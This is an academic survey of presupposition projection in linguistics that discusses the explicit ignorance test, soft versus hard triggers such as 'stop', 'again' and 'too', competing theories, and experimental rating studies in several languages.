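The pencil conversation works because the person asking about Jane knows nothing about her and so can't be taking her earlier smoking for granted. In 2001 Simons built a test on examples like this, now usually called the explicit ignorance test. The linguist makes it clear that the speaker doesn't know whether the presupposition is true, then checks whether the sentence still conveys it. With some triggers the presupposition disappears and the sentence sounds natural, but with others it survives and the sentence sounds odd, because the speaker has just admitted not knowing it.

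### The explicit ignorance test

Simons's example with negation is "I have no idea whether Jane ever smoked, but she hasn't stopped smoking." To make this natural, she asks readers to imagine that people who have given up smoking show a certain symptom, and that Jane doesn't have it. The speaker can then say that Jane hasn't stopped without knowing whether she ever smoked, and the hearer doesn't conclude that she did.

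The opening words show that the speaker isn't assuming Jane smoked, but they don't make it any less likely that she did. By contrast, the remark that Chet went straight from college to medical school is evidence that he never attended law school. If the passage about Jane were an item in a natural language inference test, the correct label for "Jane used to smoke" would be "neutral", not "contradiction".

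The speaker doesn't have to announce their ignorance if it is obvious from the situation, as it is in the pencil conversation. Roberts and Simons (2023) therefore prefer the term "evident ignorance" in *Preconditions and Projection*.

The factive verb "discover", like "stop", can lose its presupposition in context. Two people in a restaurant notice a couple at another table arguing furiously, and one of them says, "Perhaps she just discovered that he's having an affair." Neither knows the couple, so the hearer takes the affair to be part of the guess. Simons takes a similar example from Gennaro Chierchia and Sally McConnell-Ginet, in which two people know that Henry is looking for Jane but don't know where she is. One of them can say, "If Henry discovers that Jane is in New York, there'll be trouble", without suggesting that she is there.

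Context doesn't suspend the presupposition of "again" in the same way. Suppose someone meets a slight acquaintance in a video rental shop and asks, "Are you renting 'Manhattan' again?" The acquaintance has to conclude that the speaker believes, for whatever reason, that she has rented the film before. She can't take the question to be asking both whether she has rented it before and whether she is renting it now. The sentence "I don't know if Jane ever rented 'Manhattan', but perhaps she's renting it again" sounds wrong, even though the speaker admits ignorance first. It becomes acceptable if the speaker says instead that perhaps she has rented it before and is renting it again.

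#### The missing examples with negation

Simons's "again" examples use a question and "perhaps", while her clearest example with "stop" uses negation. The triggers can still be compared, because she also has "stop" in a question and "discover" under "perhaps", and both lose their presuppositions there. But she shows "again" resisting context only in questions and guesses. The matching negated sentence would be "I don't know if Jane ever rented 'Manhattan', but she isn't renting it again." This is harder to judge, since a hearer may take it to mean only that today's rental, if there is one, isn't a repeat.

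An example in Abrusán's *On the focus-sensitive presupposition triggers too, again, also, even* suggests that negation can apply to "again" in this way. Saying that Floppy will be on the run at Christmas but will never be on the run is a contradiction. Adding "again" at the end removes it. "Never" must therefore rule out a further time on the run, and the earlier escape is part of what makes it a further time.

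"Too" is even more awkward, because it is hard to tell whether "not" applies to it, and most speakers would use "either" in a negated sentence. But "Bill didn't read the proposal either" presupposes that somebody else didn't read it, so changing the word changes the presupposition being tested. Abusch used an if-clause for her ignorance example with "too". Her speaker has no idea whether John read a proposal and continues, "But if Bill read it too, let's ask them to confer." This sounds odd, as the example with "again" did.

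### Soft and hard triggers

Linguists usually take the names "soft" and "hard" from Abusch's 2002 and 2010 papers. In the usual classification, which Walker gives in *Focus, Uniqueness and Soft Presupposition Triggers*, factive verbs and verbs of change are soft, while "again", "too", "also", "even", "either" and the cleft ("it is X that ...") are hard. Romoli, in *The presuppositions of soft triggers are obligatory scalar implicatures*, counts "win" as soft because "Bill didn't win the marathon" normally suggests that he ran in it, but this suggestion can disappear when the speaker clearly doesn't know whether he ran.

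A speaker can still cancel a hard trigger's presupposition by flatly denying it. "It isn't Mary who broke the computer; nobody broke it" is emphatic but intelligible. Hard triggers do resist a context that merely shows the speaker doesn't know whether the presupposition is true.

Abusch has another test that divides the triggers the same way. Before a first meeting, someone can say that John will afterwards "either continue missing meetings or continue attending meetings". The two halves presuppose opposite things about the first meeting, but the sentence is fine because each presupposition stays within its own half. This doesn't work with "too", so it is odd to say that after the first meeting John will either miss the second one too or attend the second one too.

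The two groups also seem to differ after words such as "some". "None of these students stopped smoking" suggests that all of them used to smoke, but "Some of these students stopped smoking" doesn't. But Romoli reports Simon Charlow's observation that with "also", the suggestion still covers the whole group after "some". "Some of these students also smoke Marlboros" does suggest that all the students smoke something else.

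Several common triggers are difficult to classify as hard or soft. "Possibly no one owns this book, but if I find the owner I'll return it" is odd, which led Barbara Abbott to treat "the" as hard. But "the" also suggests that there is only one such thing, and Walker argues that this suggestion is soft. If I don't know how many solutions an equation has, I can still ask a cheerful-looking colleague, "Did you find the solution?" Whether a possessive behaves as hard or soft depends on its position in the sentence. A speaker who doesn't know whether Jane has a brother can say "if that guy she came in with is her brother", but not "if her brother comes tonight".

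Factive verbs also differ in how easily they give way to context. Karttunen noticed in 1971 that "If I discover later that I haven't told the truth, I'll confess" leaves it open whether the speaker has told the truth. If "regret" replaces "discover", the speaker seems to admit to having lied. Romoli treats all factives as soft triggers and leaves this difference to be explained separately. Thalmann and Matticchio (2025) found in an experiment that emotive predicates such as "be happy" project like hard triggers.

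### Why context can cancel some presuppositions

#### Synonyms and preconditions

Simons thinks that hearers work out the presuppositions of "stop" and "discover" from the meaning of the words and the way people converse, much as they work out implicatures. Apart from the ignorance test, her main argument is about synonyms. "Jane didn't stop laughing" suggests that she had been laughing, and still does if "quit", "cease" or "discontinue" replaces "stop". "Harry didn't realize that he was a fool" suggests that he was one, as does the same sentence with "come to know" or "become aware". If these presuppositions were separate facts about separate words, one would expect some exceptions, since a verb that meant the same as "stop" but presupposed nothing could be quite useful. The lack of exceptions suggests that the presupposition comes from the meaning that the synonyms share.

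Simons develops Stalnaker's remark that it is sometimes hard to see why anyone would raise a question without already believing something else. For example, saying that Jane hasn't stopped smoking raises the question of whether she has, and there is little reason to care about that unless she used to smoke. Simons first tries a general rule that a speaker who raises the question of whether a statement is true believes everything the statement entails, except anything equivalent to the statement itself.

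She then shows that the rule is too strong. "Jane stopped laughing" entails that Jane was laughing before and wasn't laughing afterwards, but a speaker who says "Jane didn't stop laughing" can't believe both. The rule also wrongly predicts that "Jane didn't eat the sandwich" suggests she ate something.

She suggests fixing this by treating the earlier state as a precondition of the change. Roberts and Simons have since developed this idea and offer a test for telling preconditions from other entailments. Jane's being on the ladder is "part of what allowed for" her fall, but her being off the ladder isn't. Similarly, Strasbourg's being in France is part of what allows someone to come to know that it is, but the person's belief that it is there isn't. Someone who talks about an event, even to deny it, is more likely to be assuming its preconditions than its results.

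Hearers don't have to reason this out every time. Roberts and Simons suggest that when people have often heard speakers use a verb such as "leave" while taking the starting point for granted, they come to expect the same of the next speaker. This expectation explains why a presupposition projects so effortlessly without context. But the expectation is only evidence about what the speaker assumes, so other evidence can outweigh it.

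On this account, the presupposition should disappear whenever the hearer can't reasonably suppose that the speaker is assuming it. This can happen when the speaker doesn't know whether it is true, when the speaker knows that the hearer disputes it, or when someone has just asked whether it is true. In one example with negation, A asks whether there has been a decision yet on Jane's tenure application. B, a close colleague who has just spoken to Jane, replies that Jane "isn't aware that there's been a decision". If B knew of a decision, B would have said so, so A doesn't conclude that there has been one, although "aware" is factive.

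#### Alternatives to the trigger word

Abusch starts from words that contrast with the trigger, as "lose" does with "win" and "continue" does with "stop". When someone uses one of these words, hearers assume by default that one of the contrasting statements is true. With "win", they assume that Bill either won or lost, so he took part. With "stop", they assume that Jane either stopped smoking or continued, so she smoked before. Because this is only a default assumption about the conversation, context can override it. The presupposition of "too", by contrast, is part of the word's meaning, so it remains even when the speaker doesn't know whether it is true.

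The weak point in Abusch's account is its choice of contrasting words. Abusch needed "be unaware" to be the only alternative to "know", because both imply that the thing in question is true. But Roberts and Simons point out that "Melinda doesn't KNOW that her promotion has been approved" can naturally be followed by "she just thinks it has". If "think" is also an alternative, the argument fails, since people can think things that are false. In 2010 Abusch left "know" and "stop" out of her account.

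Another problem arises when one trigger contains another. "John didn't stop winning" suggests that he used to win. Combining the alternatives of both verbs gives four possibilities: he stopped winning, stopped losing, continued winning or continued losing. If one of these is true, it follows only that he used to compete, not that he used to win.

Romoli also uses alternatives, but treats soft presuppositions as a kind of implicature. "Not every student came" suggests that some did, because a speaker who thought that none came would have made that stronger statement. Similarly, "Bill didn't win" is weaker than "Bill didn't take part", so the hearer infers that the stronger statement is false and that Bill did take part. For "stop", the alternative is "used to". "Jane hasn't stopped smoking" is weaker than "Jane never used to smoke", so it suggests that she did use to smoke.

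Whether an ordinary implicature arises depends on the topic of conversation. "Many students came" suggests "not all" in answer to "How many came?" but hardly does so in answer to "Did many come?" Romoli says that soft presuppositions are obligatory and don't vary like this. He derives them with a silent operator that means roughly "only" and negates unsaid alternatives. When the operator applies to the whole of "Bill didn't win", it adds that Bill took part. When it applies to "win" alone, underneath the negation, it adds nothing, because winning already entails taking part, so the sentence doesn't presuppose that Bill took part.

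Applying the operator in this second way weakens the sentence's meaning, so a general preference against weakening rules it out unless the context forces it. This preference replaces the unexplained preference for global over local accommodation. It also predicts that a soft presupposition disappears only when it conflicts with information in the context, including the information that the speaker doesn't know whether the presupposition is true.

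Romoli gets the right result for "John didn't stop winning" by applying the silent operator twice, once to "winning" and once to the whole sentence. But he concedes that his theory doesn't explain where the alternatives come from. For "know", he needs the alternative to be the clause after the verb, which differs from Abusch's choice. The word "know" alone isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

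#### Attention

Abrusán's *Predicting the presuppositions of soft triggers* (2011) proposes that hearers attend to the main point of a sentence, and that whatever else the sentence entails is presupposed. Abrusán identifies the main point by the time each entailment is about. In "John knows that it was raining", John's belief belongs to the time of his knowing, while the rain belongs to an earlier time. The sentence is mainly about the belief, so the rain is presupposed. The rain is still presupposed in "John knows that it is raining", because the two times coincide only by accident. People can also know about yesterday's weather. When John manages to solve an exercise, the managing and the solving have to happen at the same time, so "manage" doesn't presuppose that he solved it.

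Roberts and Simons object that Abrusán's rule wrongly predicts that "Jane is winning the race" doesn't presuppose that Jane is taking part. The rule makes this prediction because the sentence entails that she is taking part, necessarily at the same time as she is winning.

On this account, context matters because it can draw attention to more than the default main point. Abrusán, in *Focus, Evidentiality and Soft triggers*, describes two ways this can happen. One is stress. A lecturer who says "If the TA discovers that your work is PLAGIARIZED, I'll have to tell the Dean" leaves open whether the student plagiarized. If the stress is on "discovers" instead, the lecturer seems to think that the student did. The other is to use a verb to give the source of some information. If someone asks why Louise hasn't been coming to meetings and hears "Henry discovered that she's left town", the news is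 that Louise has left, and Henry is only the source. A question can use the verb in the same way, as when someone wondering why Henry is in a bad mood asks, "Did he discover that Louise is in New York?"

Abrusán says that changing the question under discussion has no effect unless the grammar of the sentence marks the change. Romoli cites an example from Abrusán's earlier work that supports this view. Someone asks, "What do you know about John?" and gets the answer, "He still didn't quit smoking." The presupposition that John used to smoke is relevant to the question, but it still projects. The pencil question, "Did she recently stop smoking?", seems to count against Abrusán's view, because it loses its presupposition without special stress or a verb that gives a source.

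Abrusán's account of hard triggers is more convincing. "Too" and "again" have to refer back to something, much as pronouns do. In Abusch's example, "if Bill read it too" requires someone else to have read the proposal, and the only candidate is John. The speaker has just said they have no idea whether John read it, so "too" has nothing to refer to and the sentence fails. On this view, all presuppositions are of one kind, and triggers differ in what else they require of the context. *Presupposition cancellation* (Abrusán 2016) extends the argument to clefts. Roberts and Simons agree that "too" needs something earlier to refer to, though they explain soft triggers differently.

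#### What the explanations predict for a mild remark

All these accounts can explain cases where the speaker plainly doesn't know whether the presupposition is true, although the pencil question is difficult for Abrusán's. They differ when the context is only suggestive, as when "He didn't finish law school" follows the remark that Chet just finished medical school.

If Romoli is right, the hearer should still conclude that Chet attended law school, unless the hearer has already inferred from the remark that Chet never went. If Roberts and Simons are right, the effect should be gradual, because the hearer is estimating how likely this speaker is to take it for granted that Chet attended. Abrusán's account would need some sign in the stress or wording, which a written sentence may not give. Abusch's default is sensitive to context, but we can't infer from that how strong a remark has to be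 to override it.

### Problems with the division

The argument from synonyms seems to prove too much. "Harriet might go to the conference too" presupposes that someone else is going, and so do the versions with "as well" and "also". By the same reasoning, the presupposition of "too" should come from conversation. Simons doesn't believe that it does, and she calls the argument "something of a double edged sword".

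She replies that a speaker can leave out "too" and still say that Harriet might go, whereas nobody can say that Jane stopped laughing without implying that she had been laughing. But this reply depends on the assumption that "too" adds nothing to what the sentence states, which she admits may beg the question. The example about Floppy counts against that assumption, since "again" apparently adds something that "never" can deny. The synonyms are good evidence that the presupposition of "stop" isn't arbitrary, but poor evidence that "stop" and "too" work differently.

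Some inferences also project without any recognised trigger. "George didn't vote for Nader", "Did George vote for Nader?" and "Perhaps George voted for Nader" all normally suggest that George voted, though the speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding that he didn't vote at all. The trigger can't be "vote", because "George didn't vote" doesn't suggest that he did, and "vote for Nader" has no entry of its own in the mental lexicon. Many phrases behave like this. "The baby didn't cry loudly" suggests that the baby cried, and "I didn't wash the windows with soap" suggests that I washed them. Yet "I didn't wash the windows" doesn't suggest that I washed something else, and Simons says she doesn't know why.

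These examples support her view that something general is at work, but they don't fit her later theory very well. It sounds wrong to say that George's voting was part of what allowed him to vote for Nader. Alex Warstadt's explanation, reported by Roberts and Simons, may fit the examples better. "Tom is not an Olympic sprinter" suggests that Tom is some kind of athlete, because Olympic sprinters are so rare that the statement would hardly be worth making about a non-athlete. Similarly, it may hardly be worth saying that George didn't vote for Nader if he might not have voted at all.

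The ignorance test doesn't always give a clear result. In 2023 Roberts and Simons wrote that the criterion for soft triggers had "never been clearly operationalized", and experiments show that triggers vary considerably in how strongly they project. The test can be unclear partly because a sentence can sound odd in an ignorance context for reasons that have little to do with presupposition. If nobody knows whether a delivery is late, "If I discover that it's late, I'll call the shipper" is fine, but "If I know that it's late, I'll call the shipper" sounds odd because "know" describes the speaker's present state of mind, and people are rarely unsure whether they know something.

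Even "stop" doesn't always give way to context. Roberts and Simons discuss a passage, from an experiment by Alexandros Kalomoiros and Florian Schwarz, in which a woman called Cynthia hasn't heard of a new kind of stingless bee. The speaker doesn't know whether she ever kept bees and says that her not having heard is understandable "if Cynthia has stopped raising bees". This sounds odd because never having kept bees would explain it just as well, so the speaker has no reason to mention only the possibility that she stopped.

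The presupposition of "continue" gives way in some contexts but not in others. "Continue" counts as soft by Abusch's test with "either ... or". But if someone sees a stranger chewing a pencil, "Maybe she continues smoking" sounds odd, while "Maybe she just stopped smoking" sounds natural. Roberts and Simons think that "continue" needs an earlier starting point to refer back to. When they supply one, a campaign to get students to give up smoking, the oddness goes away. A speaker who doesn't know whether Yasmin smokes can then say that "if she has continued to smoke", she can join a study of the campaign.

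A single example is therefore not enough to classify a trigger. The table gives the judgments that linguists report, mostly their own, for particular sentences in particular contexts. Some of the wording is shortened. "Cancelled" means the sentence is natural and the presupposition is absent.

| Trigger | Example | Context | Reported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | She hasn't stopped smoking. | The speaker has no idea whether Jane ever smoked. | Cancelled (Simons) |
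| "Stop" | If Cynthia has stopped raising bees, it makes sense that she hasn't heard. | The speaker doesn't know whether she ever kept bees. | Odd (Roberts and Simons) |
| "Discover" | Perhaps she just discovered that he's having an affair. | The speaker is watching strangers argue. | Cancelled (Simons) |
| "Aware" | She isn't aware that there's been a decision. | Someone has just asked whether there is a decision. | Cancelled (Roberts and Simons) |
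| "Know" | If I know that it's late, I'll call the shipper. | Nobody knows whether the delivery is late. | Odd (Roberts and Simons) |
| "Win" | If he won, he will celebrate tonight. | The speaker doesn't know whether Bill ran. | Cancelled (Romoli) |
| "Continue" | Maybe she continues smoking. | The speaker is watching a stranger chew a pencil. | Odd (Roberts and Simons) |
| "Continue" | If she has continued to smoke, she can join the study. | The speaker doesn't know whether Yasmin smokes, but there has been a campaign against smoking. | Cancelled (Roberts and Simons) |
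| "The" (there is one) | If I find the owner I'll return it. | Possibly no one owns the book. | Odd (Abbott, reported by Walker) |
| "The" (there is only one) | Did you find the solution? | The speaker doesn't know how many solutions there are. | Cancelled (Walker) |
| Cleft | If it is Mary who did it, she should repair it. | The speaker doesn't know whether anybody broke the computer. | Odd (Romoli) |
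| "Again" | Perhaps she's renting it again. | The speaker doesn't know whether Jane ever rented the film. | Odd (Simons) |
| "Too" | If Bill read it too, let's ask them to confer. | The speaker has no idea whether John read the proposal. | Odd (Abusch, reported by Abrusán) |
| None recognised | George didn't vote for Nader. | The speaker adds that he didn't vote at all. | Cancelled (Simons) |

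## Controlled experiments with human participants

Linguists have mostly sorted triggers by their own intuitions about a few sentences. Experimenters show the same sentences to many people and change one thing at a time, such as the trigger, the stress or what the reader knows about the people in the sentence. Most of the experiments below put the trigger in a question rather than under negation, and measure projection by asking participants how certain the speaker seems that the presupposition is true.

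### How strongly different triggers project

In *How Projective is Projective Content?*, Tonhauser, Beaver and Degen (2018) compared 19 English words and constructions, whereas earlier experiments had covered four or six. Participants imagined walking into the kitchen at a party and overhearing someone ask a question, such as Patrick asking, "Was Martha's new car, a BMW, expensive?" They then answered "Is Patrick certain that Martha's new car is a BMW?" by moving a slider between "no" (0) and "yes" (1). A high score means that the information projects.

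The researchers analysed ratings from 210 people for nine expressions and, in a second experiment, from 235 people for 12 verbs and adjectives that take a clause. Plain questions such as "Is Richie a stuntman?" served as a check, since someone who asks that is not certain that Richie is a stuntman. The table gives average scores for some of the expressions, and some of the examples are adapted.

| Expression | Example | First experiment | Second experiment |
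|---|---|---|---|
| "Be annoyed" | Is Martha's neighbor annoyed that Martha has a new BMW? | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| "Know" | Does Billy know that Martha has a new BMW? | 0.92 | – |
| "Find out" | Did Samuel find out that Raul was drinking chamomile tea? | – | 0.88 |
| "Discover" | Did Mary discover that her daughter has been biting her nails? | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| "Only" | Do these muffins only have blueberries in them? | 0.76 | – |
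| None (plain question) | Is Richie a stuntman? | 0.07 | 0.08 |

"Stop" scored between "know" and "discover". The scores for "be annoyed" and "discover" barely changed between the two experiments, even though the participants and the other items were different, so the method seems reliable.

The scores don't divide into a soft group and a hard group. Linguists usually count "be annoyed" and "be amused" as hard, but in the second experiment their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of "notice", "be aware", "realize", "see", "find out" and "learn", usually counted as soft. "Reveal", "confess" and "establish" scored lower than all of these and also differed from one another.

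This is weaker evidence against the distinction between soft and hard triggers than it looks. Linguists call a trigger soft because context easily cancels its presupposition, and these questions came with almost no context. "Notice" and "be annoyed" could get similar scores here and still behave differently after a remark that counts against the presupposition. The researchers chose only expressions that sound natural without earlier conversation, and their list has no "too", "again" or cleft, the standard examples of hard triggers.

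Tonhauser and colleagues describe two smaller studies from 2011 that did include some of these. Xue and Onea, who worked in German and put the triggers in if-clauses, found that "too" and "again" projected more strongly than "find out", which projected more strongly than "know". Smith and Hall found that "win" and "know" projected less strongly than definite descriptions such as "the queen", as expected, but that the cleft, supposedly a hard trigger, scored slightly lower than either verb. However, they tested each expression with only one piece of content, which differed between expressions, so the cleft may have scored lower because its presupposition was less believable.

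### Whether the information is the main point

According to Simons and colleagues, information projects only if it is not at issue, meaning that it doesn't address the question under discussion. Tonhauser and colleagues treated this as a matter of degree and predicted that information projects to the extent that it is not at issue. To test this, they had the same participants answer another question about each item, such as "Is Patrick asking whether Martha's new car is a BMW?"

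Expressions whose content seemed less at issue did project more strongly. The correlation between the expressions' average scores was 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second. The correlations dropped to 0.45 and 0.44 when the researchers did not average over the different contents, so much of the variation has other causes.

The two questions may be near opposites, since a person who is certain that the car is a BMW is presumably not asking whether it is. The researchers therefore measured at-issueness in a second way. In a short dialogue, Fred says, "Martha's new car, a BMW, was expensive." Carla asks, "Are you sure?", and Fred replies that he is sure that the car is a BMW. If people think this fails to answer Carla's question, then the make of the car was not the main point. Ratings from 238 new participants again correlated with the projection scores for the nine expressions,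 with a coefficient of 0.84.

So the result doesn't depend on one choice of wording, but it is still only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. To test whether the main point of a sentence affects projection, an experimenter has to change the main point while keeping the wording the same.

### Stress and intonation

In *Rational use of prosody predicts projection in manner adverb utterances*, Stevens, de Marneffe and colleagues (2017) tested whether stress affects projection. They used ten negated sentences like "Amanda didn't clap loudly", which contain no recognised presupposition trigger. Participants listened to recordings of Debby, who was hosting a party, and rated on a seven-point scale whether she was certain that Amanda clapped. Each participant heard half of the recordings with stress on the adverb and half with stress on the name, all with the same rising melody.

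The average rating from 72 participants was 5.7 with the stress on "loudly" and 4.8 with the stress on "Amanda". The question under discussion explains why the first rating was higher. Stress on "loudly" suggests that someone wants to know how Amanda clapped, which takes for granted that she did. Stress on "Amanda" suggests that someone wants to know who clapped loudly, and Amanda may not have clapped at all.

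The researchers compared the ratings with a probabilistic model of the same family as the one by Qing and colleagues. Their listener uses the melody to guess the question. If the question takes the clapping for granted, the listener is sure that Debby believes in it. Otherwise the listener has no evidence and gives it an even chance. With *p* as the probability that the question takes the clapping for granted, the predicted rating is:

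> 1 + 6 × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × ½)

If *p* is 0, the predicted rating is 4, the middle of the scale. In the model, *p* never goes above one half, because stress on "loudly" also fits broader questions, such as what Amanda did. The highest possible prediction is therefore 5.5. People gave somewhat higher ratings than predicted in both conditions, but the difference between the conditions was about as large as predicted.

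The effect also varied from sentence to sentence. The researchers suspect this is because participants had different expectations about each one, such as how likely it is that a person who didn't smile cheerfully smiled at all.

Tonhauser, de Marneffe and colleagues (2019), in *On the information structure sensitivity of projective content*, extended the comparison to "stop" and "again". Stress affected projection with both words and with adverbs like "loudly". The result for "again" is surprising because some theories had predicted that stress would not affect it. Linguists regard "again" as a hard trigger, yet it responds to at least one cue about the point the speaker is making.

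### What readers already believe

Degen and Tonhauser (2021), in *Prior beliefs modulate projection*, tested whether a presupposition's plausibility affects its projection. They paired each of 20 clauses with one of two facts. For example, "Mia drank 2 cocktails last night" came with either the fact that Mia is a college student or the fact that she is a nun. Participants read a question about whether somebody had learned or said that Mia drank the cocktails, with a verb such as "discover" or "announce", and rated how certain the person asking was that she drank them. In another part of the experiment, they rated how likely it was that Mia drank the cocktails, given the fact about her.

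The experiment had 286 participants after exclusions, and both ratings ran from 0 to 1. On average, the more favourable fact raised the likelihood rating by 0.45 and the certainty rating by 0.14. When one group of 75 people rated likelihood and a separate group of 266 rated certainty, the differences were 0.54 and 0.18. In both cases the certainty rating, which measures projection, changed about a third as much as the likelihood rating, which measures belief. People's own likelihood ratings predicted their certainty ratings better than the group averages did.

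None of these facts rules out the presupposition, since a nun can drink cocktails. In this they resemble the mild remark that Chet just finished medical school. The small average shift fits Roberts and Simons's view that such a remark has a gradual effect. It is harder to explain on a theory where a presupposition disappears only when something conflicts with it. But the average would also shift only slightly if a few participants took the nun's profession to rule out the cocktails and everyone else ignored it.

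Two earlier studies, both summarised by Degen and Tonhauser, gave conflicting results. In 2020 Mahler used negated sentences with political content, for example "Ben doesn't know that Obama improved the American economy", spoken at a meeting of either the College Democrats or the College Republicans. Participants took the speaker to be more committed to the claim when it matched the politics of the club. In 2018 Lorson compared questions with "stop", such as "Did Linda stop working as a plumber?", with the same questions about James. Men are more likely than women to be plumbers, so the presupposition should have projected more strongly for James, but Lorson found no such effect.

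The studies differ in the trigger, the embedding and the kind of belief, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A plausible explanation is that a first name is a much weaker hint than an explicit statement about the speaker's politics or Mia's profession. If so, Lorson's result reflects the weakness of the hint and is little evidence about "stop".

The 2021 experiments on 20 verbs and adjectives also bear on whether factive verbs form a class. "Inform" and "hear", which linguists don't usually count as factive, scored higher than "discover", which they do. "Inform" even scored slightly higher than "know". In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser examine the properties that supposedly set verbs like "know" apart from verbs like "think", and argue that there is no clear line between the two groups. "Know" and "think" are still far apart, but many verbs fall in between,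 so a test of factive verbs depends heavily on which ones its makers pick.

### Triggers in different languages

If presuppositions come from the meanings of words, as Simons's argument about synonyms suggests, a good translation of a trigger should project about as strongly as the original. Chen and Antomo (2024), in *Presuppositions cross-linguistically*, tested this with German and Chinese versions of the cleft, "win", "regret" and "discover". They left out "again" and "too" because their Chinese counterparts have a wider range of uses.

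Every trigger appeared in a question, and all the questions belonged to the same story. The participant plays a detective who overhears guests at a wedding where another guest has been found dead. For example, one guest asks, "Did the bartender win the singing competition in the afternoon?" The participant then rates from 1 to 7 how certain this guest is that the bartender took part. The analysis included 45 speakers of Chinese and 32 speakers of German, each of whom rated six questions per trigger.

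Language made no significant difference, either overall or for particular triggers, but the trigger did matter. "Win" scored lower than the cleft in both languages, as the distinction between soft and hard triggers predicts. However, "discover", which linguists also call soft, scored as high as the cleft and "regret".

The statistical model that the researchers fitted to the ratings implies that a typical participant would give a typical cleft the top rating about 90% of the time, and a typical question with "win" about 55% of the time. So even "win" projected at full strength more often than not, at least in a story that gave no reason to doubt that the bartender had taken part.

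Chen and Antomo suggest that the story made "discover" behave like a hard trigger. When someone has died in suspicious circumstances, it matters a great deal who noticed what. A question about whether the cameraman discovered that the bride had changed her hair ornament is therefore mainly about the cameraman, and the hair ornament becomes background. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because it used only one story. A test would need to ask the same questions in a story about a wedding where people were wondering what the bride had been doing.

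Other researchers have compared languages by asking whether a hearer can reject a presupposition with a plain "No". After "Karim stopped smoking", it is fine to reply, "No, I saw him smoking yesterday," but odd to say, "No, he never used to smoke." Cummins, Amaral and Katsos studied English triggers in this way in 2012, and in 2015 Amaral and Cummins compared the results with Spanish. According to Chen and Antomo, a direct denial of the presupposition was hardly acceptable in either language. Both languages also showed a difference between lexical and resolution triggers. Roughly, a lexical trigger such as "stop" can't apply unless its presupposition is true, while a resolution trigger such as "again" refers back to something outside the event the sentence describes. Amaral and Cummins concluded that such differences have a general logical or cognitive source and are not peculiar to English.

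The agreement between languages isn't perfect. In a comparison by Djärv and colleagues, replies with "no" to sentences with "be aware" and "realize" were less acceptable in Italian than in English. Todd Snider objects to the method itself, arguing that a reply with "no" may sound odd because "no" can't easily pick out the presupposed information, rather than because that information is in the background. In any case, a test of denial doesn't measure whether a presupposition survives under negation or in a question, so its results can't simply be combined with the certainty ratings.

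### Does context affect every trigger equally?

The distinction between soft and hard triggers implies that context and trigger type interact, so that the same fact matters more for some triggers than for others. If their effects were additive, a doubtful fact would lower the rating by the same amount whatever the trigger.

Degen and Tonhauser (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Projection inferences*. They again put their 20 verbs and adjectives in questions and used the same pairs of facts. In the first of two experiments, 505 participants rated how likely the content was, whether the speaker was asking about it and whether the speaker was certain of it. The researchers then analysed each verb separately.

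For all 20 verbs, the more likely people found the content, the more certain of it they thought the speaker was. The effect of whether the content was at issue, meaning part of the main point, depended on the verb. For 14 verbs, including all five that linguists traditionally call factive, content projected more strongly when it seemed less at issue. The pattern was reversed for "think" and "pretend", and there was no clear effect for "say", "prove" and "establish". For most verbs, the effect of plausibility didn't depend on how much the content seemed at issue.

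This evidence suggests that the effects of plausibility and verb choice are nearly additive, whereas the effect of the main point depends on the verb. That effect differs mostly between verbs like "know" and verbs like "think", not between soft and hard triggers. Analyzing each verb separately also gives better evidence of an effect's direction than of whether its size is the same for all verbs.

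The order of the tasks also makes the results harder to interpret. When participants rated what the speaker was asking about just before they rated certainty, the evidence for an effect of plausibility was weak for "discover" and "reveal" and absent for "be annoyed". The researchers ran a second experiment without the likelihood task, using likelihood ratings from other people. They conclude from both experiments that the effect of plausibility holds across the verbs.

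The Göttingen dissertation *Presuppositions at the Semantics-Pragmatics Interface* varies the discourse more directly. In two of its experiments, participants watched videos and judged how acceptable soft and hard triggers were when the presupposition was forced to be the main point and when it stayed in the background. Chen and Antomo report a related finding by Chen that Chinese learners of German were more tolerant than native speakers of presuppositions that directly answered the question under discussion. The two groups differed mainly on hard triggers.

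These judgments measure how acceptable a sentence sounds, not whether its presupposition projects. A question with "again" can sound odd in an unsuitable context because the presupposition still projects. A more direct test would put "stop" and "again" after the same supporting, neutral and cancelling remarks and ask each time how certain the speaker is of the presupposition. None of the experiments described here does that, so they only indirectly support the idea that context affects soft triggers more than hard ones.

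### From questions to negation

These effects seem to go in the same direction in negated sentences as in questions. Plausibility raised ratings for both the questions about Mia and Mahler's negated sentences about Obama. Stevens and colleagues found the effect of stress under negation, and Tonhauser had found similar evidence in 2016 for sentences with "perhaps".

The size of a rating is less likely to carry over. Someone who asks "Did Chet finish law school?" admits to not knowing something about Chet's education and might not know whether he ever enrolled, while someone who says "Chet didn't finish law school" claims to know how things turned out. One would therefore expect participants to find the second speaker more certain that Chet attended law school. The tasty pie example is an extreme case, since only the negated sentence suggests that the speaker has tried the pie.

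Even the ranking of triggers may change. In the English questions, "know" scored slightly higher than "find out", but Xue and Onea found the reverse for the corresponding German verbs in if-clauses. Tonhauser and colleagues mention the embedding as one possible reason, along with the language, the content and how the researchers put the question to participants.

Triggers can also differ in how strongly they project under other embeddings. In *Presupposition diversity*, Zevakhina and Rodina (2024) placed soft and hard triggers under verbs of attitude, reporting and emotion, and the hard ones projected more strongly. They attribute this to accommodation, which they think is always global for hard triggers but can be global or local for soft ones.

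### What a rating can show

The average score of 0.76 for "only" could come from a hundred people who all set the slider at 0.76 because they agree that the speaker is fairly certain. It could also come from 76 people who set it at 1 and 24 who set it at 0 because they disagree about whether the speaker is certain at all.

The ratings were closer to the second pattern. In the first experiment, the median for each of the nine expressions was close to 1, so at least half the participants gave very high ratings even for "only", and a minority pulled the average down. About a third of the participants gave high ratings to all nine. Disagreement also depended on the sentence. When a relative clause mentioned that Janet has a sick aunt, participants largely agreed that the speaker was certain of this, but they differed widely over whether someone who asks if Raul was stupid to cheat on his wife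 is certain that he cheated.

A middling rating from a single participant is also ambiguous. Tonhauser and colleagues point out that the participant may think the speaker is only partly committed to the information, or may assume that speakers are either committed or not and be unsure which is true of this one. The course notes *An important distinction* similarly separate the question of whether factive verbs fall into classes from the question of whether each individual inference is a matter of degree. Average ratings could form a smooth ranking even if every reader drew the inference either completely or not at all.

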